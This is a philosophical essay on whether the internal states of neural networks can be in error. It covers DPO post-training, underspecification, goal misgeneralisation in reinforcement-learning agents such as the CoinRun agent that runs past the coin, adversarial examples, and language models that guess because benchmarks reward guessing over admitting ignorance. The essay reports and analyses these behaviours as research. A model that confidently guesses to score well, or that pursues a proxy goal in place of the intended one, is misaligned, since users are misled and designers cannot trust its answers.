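The lack of competitors in gradient descent matters less because a training method that has them can change the weights in a similar way. An engineer could make a thousand copies of the network with small random changes, keep the copy with the lowest loss, and repeat. This is selection among competitors, and for small changes it moves the weights, on average, in about the same direction as gradient descent. It would be odd if the horse unit had a function after one procedure and none after the other, since in both cases the weights are as they are because of their effect on the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*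 likewise holds that the training of language models meets the teleosemantic requirement of selection. Even if that is right, it does not settle what the training selects for.

### Training on text

Language models are a hard case for teleosemantics because everything they learn comes through text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some of their internal states are nevertheless about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them so. In the peer-reviewed version (2026), the argument rests on two conditions, that a state carries information about something in the world and that a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

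They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so the text carries information about the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet they can still think about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière address the second condition by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Its ultimate functions are the broader things it achieves by predicting tokens, such as correctly describing a real state of affairs. If training selects internal states because they help with an ultimate function, those states can be correct or incorrect by a standard outside language.

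Their main argument concerns post-training. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. The developer then adjusts the model with a method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss for each pair is

*L* = −log *s*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*⁺)/*q*(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻)/*q*(*y*⁻))]), with *s*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

In the loss, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, *p* is the probability the model assigns to each, *q* is the probability an earlier copy of the model assigns to each, and *β* is a constant. Reducing the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the earlier copy. States that carry information about the world help the model produce preferred answers, so training strengthens them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant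 facts. A state can have a function and fail to perform it, so a model may still get facts wrong.

They make a more cautious argument about pre-training. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Training would then favour states that track it. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, and their main example is Othello-GPT's board state. They also suggest that examples in a prompt might create temporary functions of this kind without changing the weights.

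For the same reason, they are doubtful about CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP receives pictures of real things, but its training rewards it only for finding the right caption, and nothing obviously selects for tracking the world beyond that. Similarly, the denoising network receives light from an actual cow, but its training rewards it only for producing the right pixels.

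Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), objects that it would be odd for a relatively marginal procedure like post-training to decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training is what makes the models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability is a separate matter, since many simple organisms have states with content. This seems right, because teleosemantics is concerned with what caused a change to the weights, and a small change can have a different kind of cause from all the earlier ones.

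### Facts or the judges' beliefs

A more serious objection is about what post-training selects for, not whether it selects. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a pre-trained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. On this view, the features do have content, but it is about what people think.

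The formula for preference optimisation illustrates the objection, because facts about the world affect the loss only through the judges' choice of which answer to prefer. Suppose the judges all believe, falsely, that bats are blind. A state that tracks the facts about bats will tend to make the model say that bats can see, so training will push against that state and strengthen one that tracks what the judges believe. Where the judges are right, training will strengthen both states, so the facts explain what training kept only in those cases, while the judges' beliefs explain it in every case.

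In the judges' case, approval plays the role that food played for the frog. The small dark look mattered to the frog because it usually went with food, and the facts matter in training because they usually go with approval. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the frog's detector only had to find food often enough, but this doesn't make the facts the equivalent of food. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stipulate that the judges rank answers only by how truthful they are, but this describes what the judges were asked to do, while the updates depend on what they actually chose.

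The objection seems to succeed wherever people's opinions decide the reward, but it is weaker where they don't. If a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, the programs pass or fail whatever anyone believes. In either case, a state could be wrong about something. The model's state about bats is correct if its content is "people think bats are blind" and false if its content is "bats are blind", so telling whether the state is in error requires knowing which content it has.

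The argument about pre-training has a similar weakness, because the situation and the statistics of the text usually occur together in the training data, so selection for tracking one was also selection for tracking the other. Fodor raised this problem for the frog by imagining a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about determinate content as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be fair if the aim is to explain what a model can do, but whether a representation is wrong can depend on which candidate content it is assigned.

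In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023 issue, published in 2026) accepts that gradient descent is a form of selection and asks what determines which behavior it selects. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers directly from its mistake. For a language model, human raters penalize bad answers, and they are the ones in contact with the world. He concludes that the model has no connection to the world of its own and relies on the raters' connection.

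A standard that comes from someone else can still determine when a system is wrong. Suppose a breeder approves only dogs that find truffles for breeding, and the dogs themselves gain nothing from truffles. Several generations later, it still seems natural to say that a dog's nose has misled it when it digs where there is no truffle. Cojocariu could reply that the dog can smell truffles. He argues that a fly controls the frog's signal from moment to moment, so the signal stops when the fly goes away, whereas fires are only distant causes of a language model's weights. People can learn about uranium from books because they already have direct contact with many other things.

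Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, since going outside without a suit would kill them, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. He takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

Teleosemantics can explain the case differently. Like the model, a frog in a laboratory full of pellets doesn't update, and this is why its snapping counts as a mistake. A state that always adjusted to new surroundings would never be wrong about them. The Mars case shows that the model has no current contact with Mars, which is a good reason not to rely on its advice there. But the advice could still be about going outside, and it is dangerous only if it is about that.

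### The same weights with a different history

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a well-known predecessor of the spontaneous double in Garson's argument. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles there form an exact physical double of Davidson. This Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But no part of Swampman has a history of selection, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states are about nothing and can't be true or false.

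Many people find it hard to accept that a Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, would have no states with content because it lacks the right history. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is mistaken. In 1700, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there couldn't have been any, because water is H₂O. Whether a state has content might likewise depend on a hidden fact about its past. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

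Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two cases in which a language model gets another model's trained weights by chance. In the first, a developer trains one model normally, and a second model's random starting weights happen to match the first model's final weights exactly. They accept that the second model's states aren't about anything. They add that there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes, though even brief training would start to give its states functions. In the second case, the duplicate goes through only pre-training and arrives by luck at the weights that the first model had after post-training. Its states have whatever content pre-training can provide, but they lack any content that the matching states in the first model got from post-training.

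Ordinary copies don't raise this problem. A downloaded model has the weights it does because of the original's training, so it presumably has the same history and the same functions. Swampman is different because no process copied him from Davidson.

The point also applies to ordinary training, because two runs could in principle produce the same horse unit in different ways. In the first, the unit came to respond to dark outlines because of images of horses at night. In the second, most of the dark outlines in the training set belonged to cows, and restoring them with horse-like features brought their pixels closer to the target. On a theory like Millikan's, the response to a cow at night would be an error in the first network and correct in the second, so even a complete description of the final weights couldn't settle whether the unit had made a mistake.

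The theory makes error depend on the network's past, which may seem strange if that past makes no difference to anything the network does now. Some people will conclude that the theory is wrong. But other useful distinctions also depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even though it buys the same things as a real one until someone traces where it came from. It is less clear whether error is like this, because a person who asks if the horse unit is wrong often wants to know whether to trust it, and two identical units deserve the same trust when they receive the same pictures.

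One way to treat the duplicates alike is to make the standard depend on future selection, so that the unit's response to the cow is an error if further training would remove it. The two horse units would then get the same verdict, as would a network that arose by chance, because the same further training would change them all in the same way.

However, the verdict would depend on the further training. More pictures like the old ones might leave the response alone. Pictures of cows at night with accurate targets might remove it, and a developer who wanted the network to respond this way to horse-like cows could strengthen it. If the standard is the training that will actually happen, a network that its developer deletes tomorrow has no errors today. If it is the training that would happen under suitable conditions, we need to specify which conditions are suitable. Bence Nanay's non-historical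 theory of functions avoids this problem for organisms by asking what would contribute to their fitness. A network's only obvious equivalent of fitness is its loss on some set of data, and the proposal was supposed to determine which data count.

### What training records could add

Biologists have to reconstruct the frog's history from fossils and living relatives, but developers can keep a much better record of a network's training. They can save the training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Researchers could ablate the horse unit at each checkpoint to find out when it began to reduce the loss, and on which pictures.

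They could also work out which pictures built up a particular weight. With plain gradient descent on one picture at a time, the total change in *v* is the sum of the separate updates:

*v*(end) − *v*(start) = −*η* Σ ∂*L*ₜ/∂*v*

where *L*ₜ is the loss on the picture at step *t*. The researchers can group the terms by what each picture showed. The figures below are invented, and in both runs *v* starts at 0.1 and ends at 1.5.

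| Pictures | Change in *v*, first run | Change in *v*, second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horses at night | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Cows at night | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| All others | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | +1.4 | +1.4 |

In the first run, the horse examples strengthened the response to dark outlines and the cow examples weakened it. The response to the cow is then a side effect that training hadn't removed, and a teleosemantic theory has a good reason to call it an error. In the second run, the cow examples were responsible for most of the strengthening. No study of the finished network could provide this evidence.

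The record is limited because each picture's effect depends on the values of the other weights at the time, which earlier pictures had shaped. Many training methods also average over batches of pictures or rescale the updates, which makes it harder to divide the sum among the pictures. To check the result, researchers could retrain from an early checkpoint without the pictures of cows at night. If the response still appeared, those pictures weren't needed to produce it. Retraining would take little compute for a small denoising network but a great deal for a large language model.

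The researchers also have to choose the groups. The updates depend only on pixels, weights and losses, and the labels "horse" and "cow" come from whoever sorted the pictures. In a post on The Brains Blog about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks might have partly or wholly "alien" contents because their training differs so much from human learning. Someone who sorted the same updates by the angle of the animals' legs might find an equally clear pattern. If every dark four-legged outline in the training set belonged to a horse, the updates would be the same whether one described them as selecting for horses or for outlines.

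## Objectives that fit several functions at once

If every dark outline in a training set belongs to a horse, a network can lower its loss equally well by learning to recognise outlines or horses. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. To define it strictly, take training inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with targets *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, a loss ℓ, and two rules *f* and *g* that turn inputs into outputs. The training objective is underspecified between *f* and *g* if

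ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) = ℓ(*g*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) for every *i* from 1 to *n*, but *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for some other input *x*

Training may still produce *f* and not *g*, but the explanation must be something other than the losses, such as the network's design or its random starting weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, *β* is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D* is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not *β* and *D* separately. For instance, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a rate of 0.2 a day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Yet the share of the population infected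 at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

Earlier researchers had noticed that many different networks can fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues made what was probably the first systematic study of how this affects working systems, including image classifiers and models of patients' health risks. Their definition is looser than the one above: a pipeline (the data, the network's design and the training procedure together) is underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on new examples of the same kind.

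"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

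*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines the common claim in medical imaging that one model beats another. If two copies of the same model can differ significantly because of their random seeds, a similar gap between two different models is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's simulations that include this variation show that researchers need more evidence for such claims.

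*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) reports a deliberate search for networks that fit the same data in different ways. Using METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, it describes three high-performing networks that relied on entirely different genes from those that mattered in ten ordinary training runs. An interpretability researcher who studied only one of these networks could describe it perfectly and still have no grounds for saying it used the right genes.

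### A horse on sand

Suppose an engineer trains a small classifier to label photographs "horse" or "cow". In the training photographs, every horse stands on grass and every cow stands on bare earth. Rule *f* outputs "horse" when the animal is a horse, and rule *g* outputs "horse" when the ground is grass. Both rules give the same output for every training photograph, but different outputs for a horse on sand.

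The network has one signal *G* for grass and another signal *S* for the shape of a horse. Its horse unit combines them as *h* = *aG* + *bS*, and the network answers "horse" when *h* is greater than a threshold *c*. After each picture, training changes the two weights as follows:

*a* ← *a* + *η*(*y* − *p*)*G*

*b* ← *b* + *η*(*y* − *p*)*S*

Here *y* is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it is "cow", and *p* is the probability the network gave to "horse". Grass fills much of each horse picture, so let *G* = 5 and *S* = 1 in those pictures, and let both signals be 0 in the cow pictures. If both weights start at zero, *a* always grows five times as fast as *b*.

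If training ends with *a* = 2, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 5, the unit's activity is 10.4 for every training horse and zero for every cow. The grass contributes 10 of the 10.4. For a horse on sand, *G* is 0 and the activity is only 0.4, so the network classifies it as a cow. A network with *a* = 0 and *b* = 10.4 would have the same loss on every training picture, but it would classify the horse on sand correctly. The training data determine only 5*a* + *b*, much as early case counts determine only *β* − 1/*D*.

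By the engineer's labels, the answer "cow" is wrong. Whether the unit has made a mistake by staying nearly silent depends on the standard:

| Source of the standard | What the unit should respond to | Is its near-silence an error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Horses or grass on the training pictures, where the two labels tie; grass once the horse on sand is included | No, if the new picture counts |
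| Causal role | Whatever the capacity under study requires | Yes for telling horses from cows; no for telling grass from bare ground |
| Recovered algorithm | Grass, with a slight contribution from horse shapes | No, since 2*G* + 0.4*S* gives 0.4 |
| Training history | Whatever training selected the unit for responding to | Disputed |
| Human purpose | Horses, if the engineer wanted a horse detector | Yes |

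The answer is a clear "yes" only if we judge by human purpose. Training history seems the most promising basis for a judgment that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, because we can at least use it to ask why the unit came to respond as it does.

### Selection of and selection for

Any process that favours animals with pumping hearts also favours animals with thumping ones. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection *for*" and "selection *of*" for such cases. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates the definitions: there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

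Sober illustrated this with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes it as a cylinder with three levels separated by two perforated layers, the upper one with bigger holes. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. The toy has selected both red balls and small balls, since they are the same balls. But it has selected them for being small, because a small green ball would also have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

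Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could distinguish traits that always occur together. But in a passage that Sober quotes, Fodor accepted that the structure of the toy's mechanism settles what it sorts for. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't also settle which trait is selected for. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), he adds that biologists can separate such traits by experiment. They could stop hearts from pumping while letting them thump, muffle hearts that still pump, and compare how well the animals survive.

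An engineer can do much the same with the classifier by retraining it from the same starting weights with the horses painted out and the grass and labels unchanged. *S* is now zero, and *a* grows almost exactly as before. If she paints out the grass instead, *a* never grows at all. By this test, grass drove the updates that built the unit, so training selected it for responding to grass. The unit does respond to grass, and there was none around the horse on sand, so it worked as selected.

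The test can also fail to separate the two. Suppose *G* and *S* are both 1 in every horse picture. The two updates are then identical at every step, and each signal ends up supplying half of the unit's activity. Even with a complete record of training, the engineer can't say whether training selected the unit for responding to horses, to grass or to both together. On a selected-effect theory, the unit's function seems indeterminate.

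If we can tell from the training record that grass drove the updates, the unit has done what training selected it to do. If we can't tell from the record whether grass or horses drove them, the unit has no determinate function that it could have failed to perform. Either way, the theorist can't conclude that the unit made a mistake about the horse on sand.

A defender can object that the painting experiments covered only half of the update. The factor (*y* − *p*) contains the label, and in the engineer's pictures the labels matched the animals. Responding to grass lowered the loss only because grass appeared with the label "horse". If the engineer had shuffled the labels, a unit that responded to grass would have been useless. With the original labels, a unit that matched them by responding to horse shapes would have been as useful as the actual one. On this comparison, training selected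 the unit for matching the label, which it did by responding to grass.

Both comparisons seem legitimate. They vary different things, and the definition of selection for doesn't say which of them to vary.

### Whether different training would settle it

Defenders of teleosemantics often argue similarly about the frog. Artiga, following Goode and Griffiths, calls this the Target of Selection Argument. Frogs would not have evolved a detector for black dots if the dots had been pellets instead of flies, and they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They conclude that the frog's signal is about flies, and that black dots are only how the frog finds them.

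An engineer can continue training the network with pictures of horses on sand and cows on grass, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs. If the unit comes to respond to horses wherever they stand, this may seem to show that detecting horses was its function all along, and that its earlier weak response was an error.

But this has the same weakness as a standard based on future training, because the result depends on how she labels the new pictures. Training will favour rule *f* if she labels them by the animal and rule *g* if she labels them by the ground.

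The defender has a decent reply, that the new pictures should be labelled the same way as the old ones. Two engineers might have the same photographs. One looked at each animal and typed its name. The other wrote a script that labelled every picture from the meadow camera "horse" and every picture from the yard camera "cow". Their labels match exactly, and so do their trained networks, but the two procedures would give different labels to a cow that wandered into the meadow.

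That difference is real, and a theorist could count it as part of each network's history, since horses caused the labels in the first case and the cameras did in the second. But the updates were identical in the two runs, so the theorist would be basing the standard on how a person decided to sort the pictures. This is probably a good reason to call the unit's inactivity an error in the first network, though it is hard to see how the reason is independent of the engineer's purpose.

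The counterfactuals also fail to distinguish the content of one representation from that of another. Goode and Griffiths point out that if flies hadn't helped frogs to survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By the same argument, the frog's signal means "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other evolved representation. Similarly, if the engineer had given the label "horse" to goats, training would have produced a goat detector, so the classifier's unit would represent whatever lowers the loss, as would every other unit in every trained network.

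Goode and Griffiths attribute this result to comparing properties at different levels of explanation. A device that lets through only red balls selects for both redness and colour, and it makes no sense to choose between them. They conclude that the frog's signal has several contents, each suited to a different branch of biology, and that this indeterminacy is harmless.

Artiga disagrees about the levels. Nothing can be red without being coloured, but a coat can be warm without improving an animal's fitness, so warmth and fitness don't stand in the relation that Goode and Griffiths need. He also objects that if content depends on what an observer wants to explain, the theory is no longer naturalistic. This second objection matters more here. An ecologist and a neuroanatomist can each work with a different description of the frog, but someone who wants to know whether the unit's silence was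 an error can't accept both "horse" and "grass" as the unit's content, because the silence is an error under one and correct under the other.

Artiga thinks the Target of Selection Argument fails for another reason, because Sober's analysis doesn't support its counterfactuals. In Sober's test, the colour of a ball changes and the toy stays the same, whereas in the argument about frogs, the pond changes and a different detector evolves. Retraining likewise produces a unit with different weights, and what the new unit responds to isn't obviously evidence about what training selected the old one for.

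There may be no single answer to what a unit would have done after different training. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds. They then made 20 models from each copy by training it further, with a different seed each time, to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender followed American employment statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although only the seeds differed. If rerunning the same training can change how far a model relies on a shortcut, we have to specify a seed as well as a dataset to say what the unit would have done.

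### Agents that run past the coin

Researchers found the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a network (the agent) chooses actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

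They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from the ordinary failure of an agent that gets stuck or dies. Their definition has two parts. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and on average its path *τ* must satisfy

*p*(*τ* | agent) > *p*(*τ* | device)

The left-hand side is the probability of the path if something with a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals, and the right-hand side is the probability if something without a goal did. Comparing them can identify a goal that would explain what the agent does, but under the definition, whether that goal is wrong depends on the reward *R* that the researchers intended.

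In one respect *R* seems firmer than the labels on the photographs, because it is a program that awards ten points for a coin anywhere in a level. The part of *R* that covers coins in the middle of a level is evidence of what the programmers wanted, but it never affected the agent's weights, because no training level contained such a coin. A second program, *R*′, that awards ten points for reaching the end would have trained exactly the same agent if it had awarded them at the same moments as *R* on every training level. The objective used in training therefore doesn't settle whether the agent got it wrong.

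In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They describe this as goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. If it was meant to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would be a success, so whether the agent failed depends on what its designers intended.

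More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. On such levels, *R* and *R*′ give different rewards, so the training record can distinguish them.

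Training can favor one function over another even when the agent doesn't learn the difference. In a maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Then they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Because heading for the exact corner earned these agents less reward during training, a selected-effect theorist can treat what remains of the habit as something training hadn't yet removed, and call it an error without consulting the programmers.

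Factors other than reward also influence what an agent pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on the usual levels, then let it keep learning, without any information about reward, on levels with the coin elsewhere. This agent reportedly pursues the coin, unlike the standard agent.

### Inside a maze-solving network

These experiments studied behaviour, so they do not show whether the agent had lost track of its target or was ignoring it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the inside of one of the maze networks, which had been trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

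To test whether the network's choices were random, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. They predicted its choice from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The gain is modest, but it suggests that the choice depended partly on the layout, and they conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances.

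About halfway through the network, the activity of 11 out of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. A channel here is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In a test, the activity of these 11 channels was replaced with their activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value also often made the agent walk towards the matching part of the maze.

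Moving the actual cheese influenced the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so the network probably has other, undiscovered parts that track the cheese. Even so, the result weakens the case for diagnosing misrepresentation. The channels appear to mark the cheese wherever it is, including in mazes where the agent walks past it to the corner. If so, the network represents the cheese's location correctly but doesn't act on it. A researcher looking for a false representation to explain the unwanted behaviour might not find one.

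These measurements also don't show which goal is the right one. The network has mechanisms for reaching the cheese and a tendency to head for the corner. Both helped it during training, so calling the tendency to head for the corner a failure requires a reason to prefer reaching the cheese.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study what determines which goal an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairings, most of which it had not seen before.

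The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had rewarded this kind of consistency. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairings correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike for the earlier agent that preferred the yellow gem. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of the targets could change what it pursued.

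This helps the selected-effect theorist with one side of the dilemma. Sober's toy sorts by size because of its holes, and the design of these networks may similarly make training pick up shape when shape and colour always occur together. Many underspecified cases may then have a definite answer about which feature drove the updates. But those cases fall on the other side of the dilemma. An agent that learned to pursue crosses by training on a red cross is working as selected when it chooses a black cross over a red ring, even if its designers wanted it to collect red things.

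### Useful patterns that nobody can see

In these cases the objective failed to separate two rules, but an objective can also separate them clearly and favour the one that people don't want. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the label, so a network that ignored them would have had a higher loss. Training therefore selected for responding to ink, and the training objective conflicted with the doctors' aim.

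Adversarial examples may be a less obvious case of the same conflict. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a different answer. A classifier might label a photograph of a dog correctly and then call an almost identical copy a cat. Most people would call this a gross error. Langosco and colleagues use such examples to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a classifier is incapable or has learned something unintended.

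Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network is often responding to something real. Take a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. They call a feature *φ*, which turns an image *x* into a number, useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[*y* · *φ*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the worst small change *δ* to each image:

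E[min over *δ* of *y* · *φ*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but not robust. Training a network for accuracy on ordinary pictures rewards it for using such features, whether or not people can see them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on small photographs from ten classes. The researchers altered each photograph until a classifier gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as birds. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the patterns the alterations added, so those patterns must carry information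 about ordinary pictures.

The experiment is strong evidence against dismissing every adversarial example as a breakdown, but it doesn't make the answer "cat" correct. Suppose a pattern too faint to see usually accompanies cats, and someone adds it to a photograph of a dog. A detector for the pattern correctly signals that it is present. But if the signal means "cat", it is wrong, just as the frog's signal is wrong about a pellet if it means "fly". The experiment shows that the pattern was worth detecting, as small dark dots are for the frog.

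Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, raises the further possibility that some of these patterns are artefacts, which arise from the way a network processes its input and don't correspond directly to anything in the scene. Artefacts can still be informative. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps show where the sun was, even though the flare isn't an object in front of the camera. Buckner thinks researchers need to learn which of these patterns are artefacts and when it is safe to rely on them.

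Whether a network should rely on a useful artefact depends on the task. Relying on it may be sensible for sorting ordinary holiday photographs, but it is dangerous for reading road signs that a vandal could tamper with. An engineer can train a network for the second task by minimising the loss after the small change to each picture that increases it most, instead of the loss on the original picture. This changes the objective, so a response that helped the network meet the old objective can make it worse at meeting the new one.

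### Rewarded guesses

Language models also give answers that are false but score well on the measure used to train them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing both encourage this. They asked a model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

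Pre-training accounts for part of this. If the training text gives no clue to a person's birthday, the average loss, −log *p*, is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the 365 possible dates. But sentences that begin "Her birthday is" usually continue with a date, so a model that imitates such text will produce one. That date will be false 364 times out of 365, even though the model sampled it from the best probabilities available. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

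Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the zero points for admitting ignorance. A developer who trains or chooses models to do well on these tests will tend to get models that guess.

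They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be, and subtracting points for wrong answers. With a confidence threshold *t*, each wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a guess is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

None of this requires a false state inside the model. The model might carry an accurate signal that it has only a 20% chance of being right, and produce a date anyway because guessing has been rewarded. An interpretability researcher who found that signal would have found a correct representation behind a false answer. Under the usual scoring, such a guess scores 0.2 points on average. With the 75% threshold, it loses 2.2 points on average, although the model, its internal state and the date it gives could be the same.

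## Purposes of designers, deployers and users

The two ways of scoring a guessed birthday reflect different things people might want from a model. The usual scoring suits people who want as many right answers as possible, and the other suits people who also want the model to admit when it doesn't know. Purposes like these set the standards for most things people make. For example, a kettle that won't heat is faulty because somebody made it to boil water.

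Artefacts, the things people make or adapt for a purpose, seem to get their functions from intentions in at least two ways. A designer can make a thing for a particular use, and a user can give it a use its maker never thought of, such as holding a door open with an old flat iron. Neither way requires past success. Many early flying machines never left the ground, and they count as failures because their builders meant them to fly. Flying could be their selected function only if earlier machines had flown.

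The parts of an ordinary artefact get their functions in a similar way. An engineer puts a thermostat in a kettle because she believes it will cut off the current when the water boils. If the thermostat cuts off the current at 60 degrees, she knows which part has failed and what it failed to do.

### Parts that nobody designed

The engineer who trains a horse classifier intends the whole system to label horses, but she has no beliefs about the horse unit and may not know it exists. Ruyant makes the same point about language models in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. An algorithm sets their parameters, and their builders don't choose any parameter with an interpretation in mind.

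The philosopher Clint Hurshman drew a sceptical conclusion from this in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). Iwan Williams summarises Hurshman's argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a talk at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. (Metasemantics asks what gives something its meaning, and an etiological function is one that comes from a thing's history, as selected functions do.) The argument is roughly this:

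1. A component gets a function from engineers' intentions only if the engineers have suitable beliefs about how it works.
2. The engineers of opaque neural networks have no such beliefs about the components.
3. So those components have no functions that come from engineers' intentions.

If this is right, people's purposes can make the classifier wrong about a horse, but they can't make any unit inside it wrong.

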